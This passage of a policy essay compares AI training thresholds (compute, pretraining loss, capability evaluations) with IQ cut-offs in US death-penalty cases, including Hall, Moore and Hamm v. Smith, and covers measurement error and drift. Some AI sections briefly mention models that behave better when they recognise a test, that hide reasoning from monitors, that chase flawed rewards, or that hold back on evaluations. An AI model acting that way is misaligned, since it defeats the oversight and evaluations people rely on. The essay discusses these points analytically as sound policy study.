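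That assumption now looks doubtful at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's totals cover all the later training that SB 53 counts, those models fall outside California's definition, and the American threshold misses some of the models it was written for.

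This failure comes more from the cut-off than from using compute as the measure, since a lower threshold would catch more of these models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Another candidate measure becomes available at the end of pretraining. Engineers show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The *pretraining loss*, or *log-perplexity*, averages the results over all *N* tokens:

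loss = −(1 / N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Better predictions bring the loss down.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed building safety standards on this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that much of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. He published losses for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that the losses cover 13 models and were measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training.

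According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. These losses correspond to a typical probability of roughly 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

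He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limits would be an industry standard, with no legal force unless a legislature adopted them.

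Loss has advantages for this purpose. It summarises broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary benchmarks. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop before a model learns to act on its own.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Laboratories' figures are hard to compare. A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, which is a problem for anyone choosing a cut-off. Loss also leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go, since some text is unpredictable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the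 AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. At present, a limit of 0.70 would be an extrapolation from the few past cases in which capabilities appeared unexpectedly.

The comparison between companies is easier to fix. Suppose two equally good models assign the same probability to a passage, so each has a total loss of 1,170. The loss per token is 0.90 if one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, and 0.65 if the other's splits it into 1,800. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a limit that ignored this would make its models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens removes the effect, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble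 a shared set of test text.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the losses of his company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a much better guide to capability than total compute, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

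One is that loss is blind to reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared losses with scores on its internal version of Epoch's capability index, and 机器之心 gives the figures from its charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
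| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company used its own test text and its own tokens, so the gap between 0.9 and 0.28 shows nothing about which company is ahead.)

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though the two models have practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a worse case for the proposal, because a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed o3, the more capable model, which scores 12 points higher. This comparison depends only on how the index ranks the two models, and its rankings are more trustworthy than the distances between its scores.

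Larger comparisons also show a loose connection between loss and capability. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, though OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens in between and may not have corrected for that. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The capability index has not sped up nearly as much.

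A more systematic test suggests that loss captures perhaps half of what a regulator would want to slow down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on Epoch's index from their loss and release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the same pattern held at the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, with good reason, because no company in his data was working under a cap. Companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into improvements it didn't restrict.

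Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. A model that never produced the letter Z would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, which would make its loss infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. Larsen and colleagues use this example to show that a model can fail the measure completely and still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice a missing Z, but there are subtler methods, such as changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective, and a company might have legitimate reasons for either. Kaplan argues that customers don't pay for a low loss, whereas a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

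Kaplan's final objection concerns consequences, which Messick would have counted as part of validity. He argues that if a rule capped pretraining, laboratories would take smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the reward for even one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As preliminary evidence that larger base models are easier to align, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models from the same generation. Misbehaviour scores fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit.

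OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this and that one of Anthropic's models had become better at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he expects the AI systems that monitor models to improve too. Neither company has published evidence that settles which danger is greater.

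They are closer on policy than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica also wants more attention to AI's share of research work and to progress in monitoring. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing development but would welcome even a simple cap on loss, because it could be the first part of a fuller standard. But the evidence from GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests that a legislature shouldn't adopt loss as its only trigger.

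### Whether capability evaluations measure capabilities

Kaplan's objections all support testing the finished model. Capability evaluations come closest to measuring the construct, since a model has to find security flaws to score well on a test of finding them. But many benchmarks have weak support for the conclusions people draw from them. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measures of abstract abilities, such as reasoning, that have no agreed definition. Only about half came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

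The review covers academic benchmarks, most of which were not designed for regulation, so it doesn't show that tests for dangerous capabilities are equally poor. But the same questions apply to those tests. Bean and colleagues define *content validity* as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. A multiple-choice exam about viruses covers some of the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon, but none of the practical laboratory skill. A model could pass it and be little help to a would-be attacker, or fail it and still be good at working out why an experiment went wrong.

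Criterion evidence is even scarcer. Sackett's team could draw on decades of employee performance records, but evaluators have no comparable record of biological attacks carried out with AI help, and can't create one. The closest substitute is a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, which is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Without such trials, a regulator who sets a pass mark has to rely on experts' opinions about what a score would mean in practice.

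Even the scoring inference can fail. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years one of the most widely reported AI benchmarks, contain errors. A model therefore can't legitimately score much above 93%, so a legal duty that began at 95% would not apply to any model with a legitimate score.

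## Cut-offs and measurement error

Evidence that a test is valid rarely settles where its cut-off should be. Until 1973, the American professional association whose manual defined intellectual disability set the IQ cut-off at one standard deviation below the mean, or about 85. That year's edition lowered it to two standard deviations below the mean, or about 70. If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of people fall below the old cut-off and 2.3% below the new one. In a country of some 210 million people, that is roughly 33 million people under the old cut-off and 5 million under the new one.

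Most of those 33 million had never had a diagnosis, since both editions also required problems in everyday behaviour. But some 28 million people no longer met the intelligence part of the definition, though their abilities had not changed. The definition changed amid complaints that schools were labelling too many children, many of them poor or Black. Whether it is worse to label a child wrongly or to miss one who needs help is a policy question that a better test would not have settled.

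### The standard error of measurement

A cut-off would be easier to apply if people got the same score every time. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a death-penalty case, lists some of the reasons they don't, including the person's health, practice from earlier tests, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses. Testing specialists use a simple model:

observed score = true score + error

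*True score* is a technical term for the average a person would get over many independent testings. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

A test's *reliability* is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores. Error accounts for the rest, 1 − reliability, and taking the square root turns that share into points on the scale:

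standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.97, the standard error is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. About 95% of errors are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 5.1 points, so an observed score of 71 is compatible with true scores from roughly 66 to 76. The Court gave the same range. It also cited average standard errors of 2.16 and 2.30 points for two leading tests, which imply reliabilities of about 0.98.

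These figures make the tests look somewhat more reliable than they are. Publishers usually estimate reliability from how well the parts of a test agree within one sitting, which leaves out anything that affects the whole sitting, such as a bad night's sleep.

Someone also has to decide how wide a range to use, and that choice changes a court's practical cut-off. With a standard error of 2.6 points, a range of one standard error on either side of the score covers about 68% of errors, and the highest whole score whose range reaches 70 is 72. A range of two standard errors covers about 95%, and the highest such score is 75, three points higher.

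### From *Atkins* to *Moore*

One psychologist told a Virginia jury that Daryl Atkins had an IQ of 59, and another said his intelligence was at least average, as Justice Clarence Thomas recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). The jury sentenced Atkins to death. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court held that executing people with intellectual disability violates the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

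The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarises the reasoning. Impaired intellect makes a person less culpable, which weakens the case for retribution. It also makes him less able to control his conduct by thinking about the penalty, which weakens the case for deterrence. Opinion had shifted too, and the number of death-penalty states that exempted intellectually disabled defendants rose from two in 1989 to eighteen by 2002.

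The Court left the details to the states, but it referred to clinical definitions with three criteria: significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, significant limitations in *adaptive functioning* (how well someone copes with ordinary life), and onset before the age of 18. One definition that the Court cited requires significant limitations in at least two areas from a list that includes communication, self-care, work and safety. Evidence of these limitations comes from school records, medical histories and people who knew the defendant as a child. This evidence is less precise than a test score, but its errors have different causes. For example, if a sister wrongly remembers that her brother learned to talk late, nothing that happened during his test caused her mistake.

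Freddie Lee Hall's case depended on whether a court would consider evidence of intellectual disability beyond his IQ scores. Over 40 years he had nine IQ evaluations, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left scores from 71 to 80. Florida's courts required a score of 70 or below before a defendant could present other evidence, so they did not consider that Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled or that his siblings remembered how slowly he had learned to speak.

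The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down five to four. It found that Florida had treated the score as conclusive when specialists would consider other evidence, and had ignored the score's imprecision. It held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present evidence about adaptive functioning. The Court counted at most nine states with a strict cut-off at 70. It did not rule out strict cut-offs at 75 or higher, because Hall had not challenged them.

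Texas's highest criminal court then tried to narrow the margin in the case of Bobby Moore, whose score of 74 had an error range of 69 to 79. The court concluded that his true score was probably in the upper part of that range, because he might have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court held that facts about one defendant could not narrow the test's error range. Since the range reached 70, the Texas court had to consider his adaptive functioning.

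The rule is statistically debatable, because depression on the day of the test is evidence that a score is too low. It makes more sense as a restraint on judges. A standard error describes the test takers as a group, and a judge who may adjust it for one defendant can nearly always find a reason to do so.

The Court also criticised how the Texas judges had assessed Moore's everyday abilities. They had emphasised what he could do, including how he had improved in prison, when the criterion concerns what a person cannot do. After the Court's decision, the Texas judges ruled against him again. In 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court reversed them a second time and concluded that Moore had an intellectual disability.

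### *Hamm v. Smith*

None of these rulings explained how to treat several scores from the same person. An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a 1997 murder. He had taken five IQ tests over about 35 years and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a defendant to prove that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below.

The psychologist who obtained the 72 testified that Smith's IQ could be anywhere from 69 to 75, a range of only one standard error (three points) on each side. The state's expert reported a 95% range of 70 to 79 for one of the 74s, and Smith's expert reported 72 to 83 for the 78. A federal trial judge called it a "close case", turned to adaptive functioning and found Smith intellectually disabled.

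An appeals court agreed. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to ask whether the low end of one score's range had determined the ruling, and the appeals court replied that it had weighed the evidence as a whole. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without answering, with four justices dissenting. The ruling in Smith's favour stands, so Alabama cannot execute him.

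Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the U.S. Supreme Court was right to stop because Alabama had not asked the trial judge to combine the scores by any formula and none of the three experts had used one. All the parties also agreed that the Constitution prescribes no particular method.

### What five scores add up to

Smith's scores average 74.6, but a person who averages 74.6 on five tests ranks lower than someone who scores 74.6 on one. Some people who score that low on a single test were having a bad day and will do better on the others, so fewer people average 74.6 or less across all five. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.9, the standard deviation of a five-test average is:

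15 × √((1 + 4 × 0.9) / 5) ≈ 14.4

Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100, which is 1.77 of these smaller standard deviations. On the usual IQ scale, that gives a composite of 100 − 15 × 1.77, or about 73.5.

The composite score depends on the assumed correlation between the tests. At 0.8 the composite is 72.3, and at 0.64 it falls just below 70, because doing badly on every test is more unusual when the tests are less correlated. A correlation of 0.64 would be low for two good tests that adults take a few months apart, but it is more plausible here because Smith took two of his tests at school.

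The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities told the Court that when someone's scores cluster far from 100, the true score is probably even further away. It attributed this to regression to the mean, which would instead put the expected true score closer to 100. Under the assumptions above, Smith's expected score on a sixth test would be about 75, slightly closer to 100 than his average. The composite better supports the association's conclusion, but it describes his rank in the population, not his expected next score.

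A composite has a standard error too. If each test has a standard error of 2.6 and the errors are independent, the composite's is about 1.2, and its 95% range runs from about 71 to 76, which excludes 70. But tests with a reliability of 0.97 should correlate more strongly than 0.9 if they measure exactly the same thing, so each score must partly reflect that test's particular questions or how the person was doing that year. If an expert counts all of this variation as error, the composite's standard error rises to about 2.2 and the range widens to between 69 and 78. Two competent experts could therefore use the same five scores and the same correlation and disagree about whether the evidence rules out an IQ of 70.

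Both calculations assume that an error on one test has nothing to do with errors on the others. Some errors affect every test, such as an undiagnosed hearing problem or, in the other direction, outdated norms, which can inflate each score. For errors with a shared part and an independent part:

standard error of the average = √(shared² + independent² / number of tests)

Suppose the error shared by all the tests and the error specific to each test both have a standard deviation of two points. The standard error is then 2.8 points for one test, 2.2 for the average of five, and 2.0 for the average of a hundred. More testing cannot bring it below the two points of shared error.

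Smith's scores agree closely. Their standard deviation is 2.2, which is about what independent errors would produce. But this spread doesn't measure shared error, which moves all the scores together. In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a flawed test, or consistently flawed administration, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. Arizona's supreme court had overlooked this in 2006, when it reasoned that the state's law accounts for the margin of error by requiring multiple tests.

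### The dissenters' case

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent in *Hamm*. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of it, and Thomas joined all of it and would also overrule *Atkins*. Alito reads *Hall* as allowing a state to require an IQ of 70 or below if its courts take account of error. In his view, a state may use any sound method to estimate a defendant's IQ from several scores, and may reject the claim without considering adaptive functioning if the estimate is above 70.

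Alito takes three methods from a handbook of the American Psychological Association. A court can calculate a composite score and check whether its range reaches 70. If the defendant hasn't supplied the statistics needed for that, the court can use the median, but only if the 95% ranges of all the scores overlap. Or it can rely on an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Alito argues that without such rules a defendant's life depends on which expert the judge believes. The trial judge had said that Smith's case "largely" came down to which expert to believe.

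In a part of the opinion that only Thomas joined, Alito attacks the use of the low end of the error range around a defendant's lowest score. He imagines a defendant who takes a test every year at school and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. A court that looked only at the 71 would ignore eleven higher scores.

He is right, and the problem gets worse with every test. Someone with a true score of 78 has about a 12% chance of scoring 75 or below on one test, and the 95% range around such a score reaches 70. Over five tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one such score is about 48%. Under a rule based on the lowest score, defendants would therefore benefit from taking more tests.

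Alito's claim that higher scores deserve more weight is less convincing. He reasons that anxiety, tiredness and faking can lower a score, while nothing makes a test overestimate intelligence. But practice and lucky guesses, both on the list in *Hall*, can raise a score.

The freedom he would give states would also let them choose the outcome by picking a method after seeing the scores, a weakness Roberts noticed at oral argument. Alabama had offered several methods, including the median, the average and the highest score. JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* reports that Roberts asked about a defendant with scores of 69, 68, 69, 69 and 75. His median is 69, his average is 70 and his highest score is 75, so the first two methods would help him and the third would not. When Alabama's lawyer leaned towards the highest score, Roberts said this might look "a little results-oriented". The dissenters' position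 would be much stronger if states had to fix a method in advance, but Sotomayor could find no legislature or appeals court that had adopted one.

For Smith, the choice of method hardly mattered, because the median, the average, the composite and the highest score are all above 70. The real dispute was over adaptive functioning. The trial judge had considered Smith's failure to keep a bank account and his difficulty buying groceries. Alito objected that if a judge may not raise an IQ estimate because the defendant was depressed during the test, he surely may not lower one because the defendant has difficulty buying groceries. Sotomayor replied that the judge had not adjusted any score. She argued that the criterion is intellectual functioning and that IQ is only one kind of evidence for it.

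Alito's objection works if the construct is the true score on an IQ test. But the ban on executions rests on reduced culpability, which depends on how a person reasons outside the testing room, so Sotomayor's reading fits the ban's purpose better. The evidence is still mixed under her reading, since Smith's school classed him as intellectually disabled in seventh grade, yet he read at an eleventh-grade level as an adult.

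### Error in compute estimates

Compute thresholds have a milder form of the same problem near the cut-off. The 30% margin in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines is calculated from the figure the provider reports, so any estimate between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ operations has a range that includes values on both sides of the EU's threshold.

The guidelines treat such estimates somewhat as Florida treated a score of 71. A provider must notify the Commission if its estimate is above 10²⁵, but not if it is below, even when the margin of error extends past the threshold. But the provider must document its assumptions and uncertainties, and keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. That makes the rule far more defensible than Florida's. Nobody can go back and measure Smith's intelligence at 17, but the error in a compute estimate should shrink,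 because an estimate made before training depends on plans, while a later one can use records of the chips used.

Repeating a calculation won't remove an error in its assumptions. A provider that assumes its chips run at 40% of their top speed, when they run at 50%, will underestimate the compute used in every training run by a fifth. The guidelines allow two methods, one based on chip usage and the other on the model's design. A provider near the threshold could learn more by using both than by repeating either, because the two methods are likely to go wrong for different reasons.

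The error from using compute as a stand-in for capability is also much larger than the 30% error the Commission allows in counting compute. The extra training that turned GPT-4o into the far more capable o1 probably added less than 10% to the operation count, which is under a third of the allowed error.

### Error in capability evaluations

Evaluations need their own error ranges. Take a model that finds 130 of 200 hidden security flaws, a score of 65%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that the regulator cares about, the standard error of the score is:

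√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 58% to 72%. A pass mark of 70% would fall within that range, just as an IQ cut-off of 70 falls within the margin of error for a defendant who scores 71. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 flaws come from 20 programs, ten in each, and that a model which finds one flaw in a program tends to find the others. The number of results would then overstate the amount of evidence, as it did with Smith's tests. If results within a program correlate at 0.5, the test contains about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 36, independent tasks, and the range widens to between about 50% and 80%.

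Evaluators can also fail to draw out everything a model can do, which is called *under-elicitation*. If a model has a 30% chance of finding each flaw on a single attempt, and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding a given flaw at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a score of about 30%, but an attacker can keep trying and will usually know when an attack has worked.

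Under-elicitation always lowers the score, so an ordinary symmetric error range is misleading. Averaging several evaluations doesn't help if all the evaluators used weak tools, and a developer or model that holds back on purpose makes the problem worse. Some errors raise the score, for instance when test answers have leaked into a model's training data. Once evaluators have ruled those out, they should generally trust the highest score most. Alito's argument about IQ is sounder when applied to AI, because one real success proves that a model can do a task, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

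### Handling doubtful cases

The simplest remedy is to screen at a looser cut-off than the one that matters, as Arizona does at 75. With a standard error of 2.6, a defendant whose true score is 69 has about a 35% chance of scoring above 70 on one test, but only a 1% chance of scoring above 75. Screening at 75 therefore catches nearly everyone whose true score is 70 or below, but it also catches many others. A defendant with a true score of 73 has a 12% chance of scoring 70 or below and a 78% chance of scoring 75 or below. Crossing a looser cut-off, whether for IQ or for compute, should therefore lead only to closer examination.

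A legislature can also keep its cut-off and treat a band around it as inconclusive, which is roughly what *Hall* did for scores from 71 to 75. The band has cut-offs too, so a defendant who scores 76 may miss a hearing by one point. The EU could easily adopt a band by requiring providers with estimates between 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ to repeat the count by the other approach or let an outside auditor check it.

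Unlike either remedy, a second criterion adds information about the person or the model, so it can reduce both kinds of mistake at once if its errors are largely separate from those of the first. Compute and capability evaluations make a good pair because poor elicitation doesn't affect an operation count. Two hacking tests run by the same team with the same tools make a worse pair.

How a law combines its criteria also matters. Alabama requires low intellectual functioning *and* poor adaptive functioning, which excludes people who test badly but cope well. If a court insists on a score of 70 or below, it also excludes people who cope badly but score 71. The EU's rules work more like an *or*, because a model can enter the higher level through its compute or through a Commission decision about its capabilities or impact. This design is better when the worst mistake is to miss a dangerous model.

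Some cases will remain doubtful under any method, and a presumption determines who loses them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model above 10²⁵ operations must produce evidence "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Smith likewise had to prove that he qualified for an exemption. This burden is easier to justify in the EU, where a mistake means that a company pays for safety work it didn't need, than in Alabama, where a mistake can mean that the state executes someone whom the Constitution protects.

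## Drift: when the scale moves and the legal number stays

*Drift* is a change over time in the relation between a fixed number and the construct it stands for, as when an IQ test's norms go out of date. Random error raises some scores and lowers others, and it stays the same size as a test ages. Drift usually grows with time and moves everyone's score in the same direction, so Joseph Smith could have taken a hundred IQ tests without finding out whether their norms were out of date. Drift can in effect shift a legal cut-off without anyone voting on it, but anyone who knows the yearly rate can correct for it.

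### The Flynn effect

James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found drift in IQ scores by reading test manuals. Publishers usually gave the new and previous editions of a test to the same group of people, to show that the two agreed. The scores correlated well, but people always did better on the older test. In one example from Flynn's *Searching for Justice*, a group averaged 100 on a Wechsler test for children with 1972 norms and 108 on the version with norms from 1947 and 1948. The only explanation he could see was that the later norm sample had performed better, so children needed more correct answers to count as average.

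In 1984 Flynn published results from 73 studies, covering about 7,500 people who had each taken two or more tests. White Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. His 1987 paper covered 14 countries and included Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. The gains on Raven's were the largest of all, although Flynn and Arthur Jensen, the defender of *g*, had both expected them to be small because schools don't teach such puzzles. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

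Flynn did not believe that the Dutch had become that much more intelligent. If they had, a teacher with an IQ of 110 would have been brighter than 75% of her senior students in 1952 but only 25% in 1982, and he doubted that Dutch teachers had experienced this. Researchers still disagree about the causes, which may include better nutrition, longer schooling and smaller families.

Later work broadly confirmed his rate. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 285 studies, Lisa Trahan and colleagues found an average gain of 2.3 points a decade, and 2.9 points for the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests published since 1972. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, which pools data on almost four million people in 31 countries, gives 2.8 points a decade, with smaller gains in recent decades.

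In some countries scores have started to fall. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Danish conscripts' scores declined from the early 2000s and Finnish conscripts' after 1997. Norwegian scores in arithmetic and vocabulary dropped sharply from the mid-1990s. Part of the Norwegian decline may come from the test itself, since an old vocabulary test gets harder as its words go out of use. A correction that assumes steady gains would make these countries' scores less accurate.

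### What ageing norms do to a cut-off

Suppose that scores rise by 0.3 points a year and a psychologist uses a test with 20-year-old norms:

overstatement = 0.3 × 20 = 6 points

When a test's norms are six points out of date, a recorded 74 corresponds to 68 on current norms. A person would have to score below 64 on current norms, 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, to get a recorded score below 70. About 0.8% of people do, compared with the 2.3% who score below 70 on a newly normed test.

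Testing specialists disagree about when norms are too old to use. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, notes that some review systems call norms outdated after eight years and others after 20. At Flynn's rate, the shorter limit allows an error of 2.4 points and the longer one 6 points.

When a publisher collects new norms, the accumulated drift disappears at once. Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci studied this effect in a 2003 paper that used nearly 9,000 special-education assessments from nine places in the United States. Schools retest these children every few years. Some children took the same edition of the Wechsler test twice, while others took the old edition first and the re-normed one later. Among children who had scored in the borderline or mildly disabled range, those who switched editions lost an average of 5.6 points. School psychologists were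 also more likely to classify the children who switched as intellectually disabled than similar children who repeated the same edition.

The comparison with children who repeated the same edition helps separate the effect of the new norms from the effects of practice and growing older. The schools didn't assign children to editions at random, but the date of the switch depended mainly on the publisher. The size of the drop also fits Flynn's rate, which predicts a drop of 5.1 points for editions normed about 17 years apart.

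Whether a child near the cut-off qualified for services therefore depended partly on the year of the test. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* describes a cycle in which children move from just below 70 to just above it as scores rise, and many fall back below 70 when the test is next revised.

### Correcting one defendant's score

A school can retest a child on current norms, but courts often have to interpret a score that a defendant got decades ago, because intellectual disability must begin in childhood. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, quote Cecil Reynolds and colleagues, who wrote that "to do less is to do wrong" in an earlier defence of using this correction in capital cases.

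Correcting for the Flynn effect can decide whether a defendant's error range reaches 70. In one Alabama case, a prisoner named Ferguson scored 77. According to *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard*, adjusting for the Flynn effect and measurement error gave a 95% range of 69.4 to 78.4. That range is centered on 73.9, about three points below his score. A range of the same width centered on 77 would have gone no lower than 72.5.

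Courts have gone in different directions:

- A federal appeals court held in 2005, in *Walker v. True*, that a judge should have considered evidence of the Flynn effect.
- Kentucky's supreme court refused to adjust scores that same year, because the legislature had written a plain 70 into the statute.
- Texas's highest criminal court ruled in 2014 that judges could treat old norms as a reason to doubt a score but could not subtract points.

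Judges on the same panel have disagreed too. In *Byron Black v. Wayne Carpenter*, a 2017 Sixth Circuit case from Tennessee, the chief judge declined to join the majority's discussion of the adjustment. He thought the discussion was unnecessary because Black's childhood scores would have stayed above 70 after correction for both drift and measurement error.

Some psychologists also oppose the correction. In a 2008 article, Leigh Hagan and colleagues argued that adjusting individual scores was not the profession's standard practice. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022) in a Florida death-penalty case reprints the article. Clinicians seldom need a formula because they can treat a score as a range and use their judgement. The rarity of the practice in clinics is therefore a weak reason for a court with a strict cut-off to ignore a known error.

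A better objection is that the rate may have changed. Winter and colleagues used data from the newest Wechsler test for adults, published in 2024. The publisher gave 186 people both the new edition and the previous one, and they averaged 1.9 points higher on the older test. The two sets of norms are about 15 years apart, so the rate is only 1.2 points a decade. A second comparison, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same rate.

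Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the usual three points. The usual rate predicts a gap of about 4.6 points between the two editions, but the actual gap was 1.9. Their correlation of 0.92 implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for that gap. But the new edition calculates IQ from seven subtests instead of ten, and drift varies by type of question, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from the new mix.

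Winter and colleagues give the example of a prisoner they call Jerome D., who scored 80 in 2024 on a test whose norms were 16.5 years old. His state required an adjusted score of 75 or below. A correction of three points a decade lowered his score by five points to 75, so he qualified. He would not have qualified if the correction had been 1.2 points a decade, because his adjusted score would have been 78.

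The rate may also differ for people near the cut-off. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those above 130 and fell by 4.9 points a decade among those below 70. If that pattern held for defendants, courts should add points to old scores. But the study used a short visual-reasoning test. Kanaya's records show the usual direction, as does a comparison of two Wechsler editions among 49 low-scoring adults, which gave 2.8 points a decade. The evidence for reversing the correction is thin, but it is a good reason not to treat the rate of 0.3 points a year as fixed.

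The correction also assumes that a legal cut-off of 70 refers to a position in today's population. Flynn's findings make it hard to argue that an IQ cut-off instead marks a fixed level of reasoning needed for culpability, regardless of how other people score. He estimated that at least 70% of late nineteenth-century Britons would score below 75 on late twentieth-century norms, yet nobody thinks that most Victorians were too impaired to be fully responsible for a crime. IQ is too poor a measure of absolute ability across generations to define such a level, so courts should correct for old norms. They would do better to use the rate measured between the particular editions involved than a universal 0.3, and to widen the error range to allow for doubt about the rate.

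### Growing budgets and a fixed compute line

The kind of drift that makes an AI threshold inaccurate depends on whether its construct is relative or absolute. The EU's construct is relative, so as developers spend more on training, a fixed operation count covers more models that are far from the frontier.

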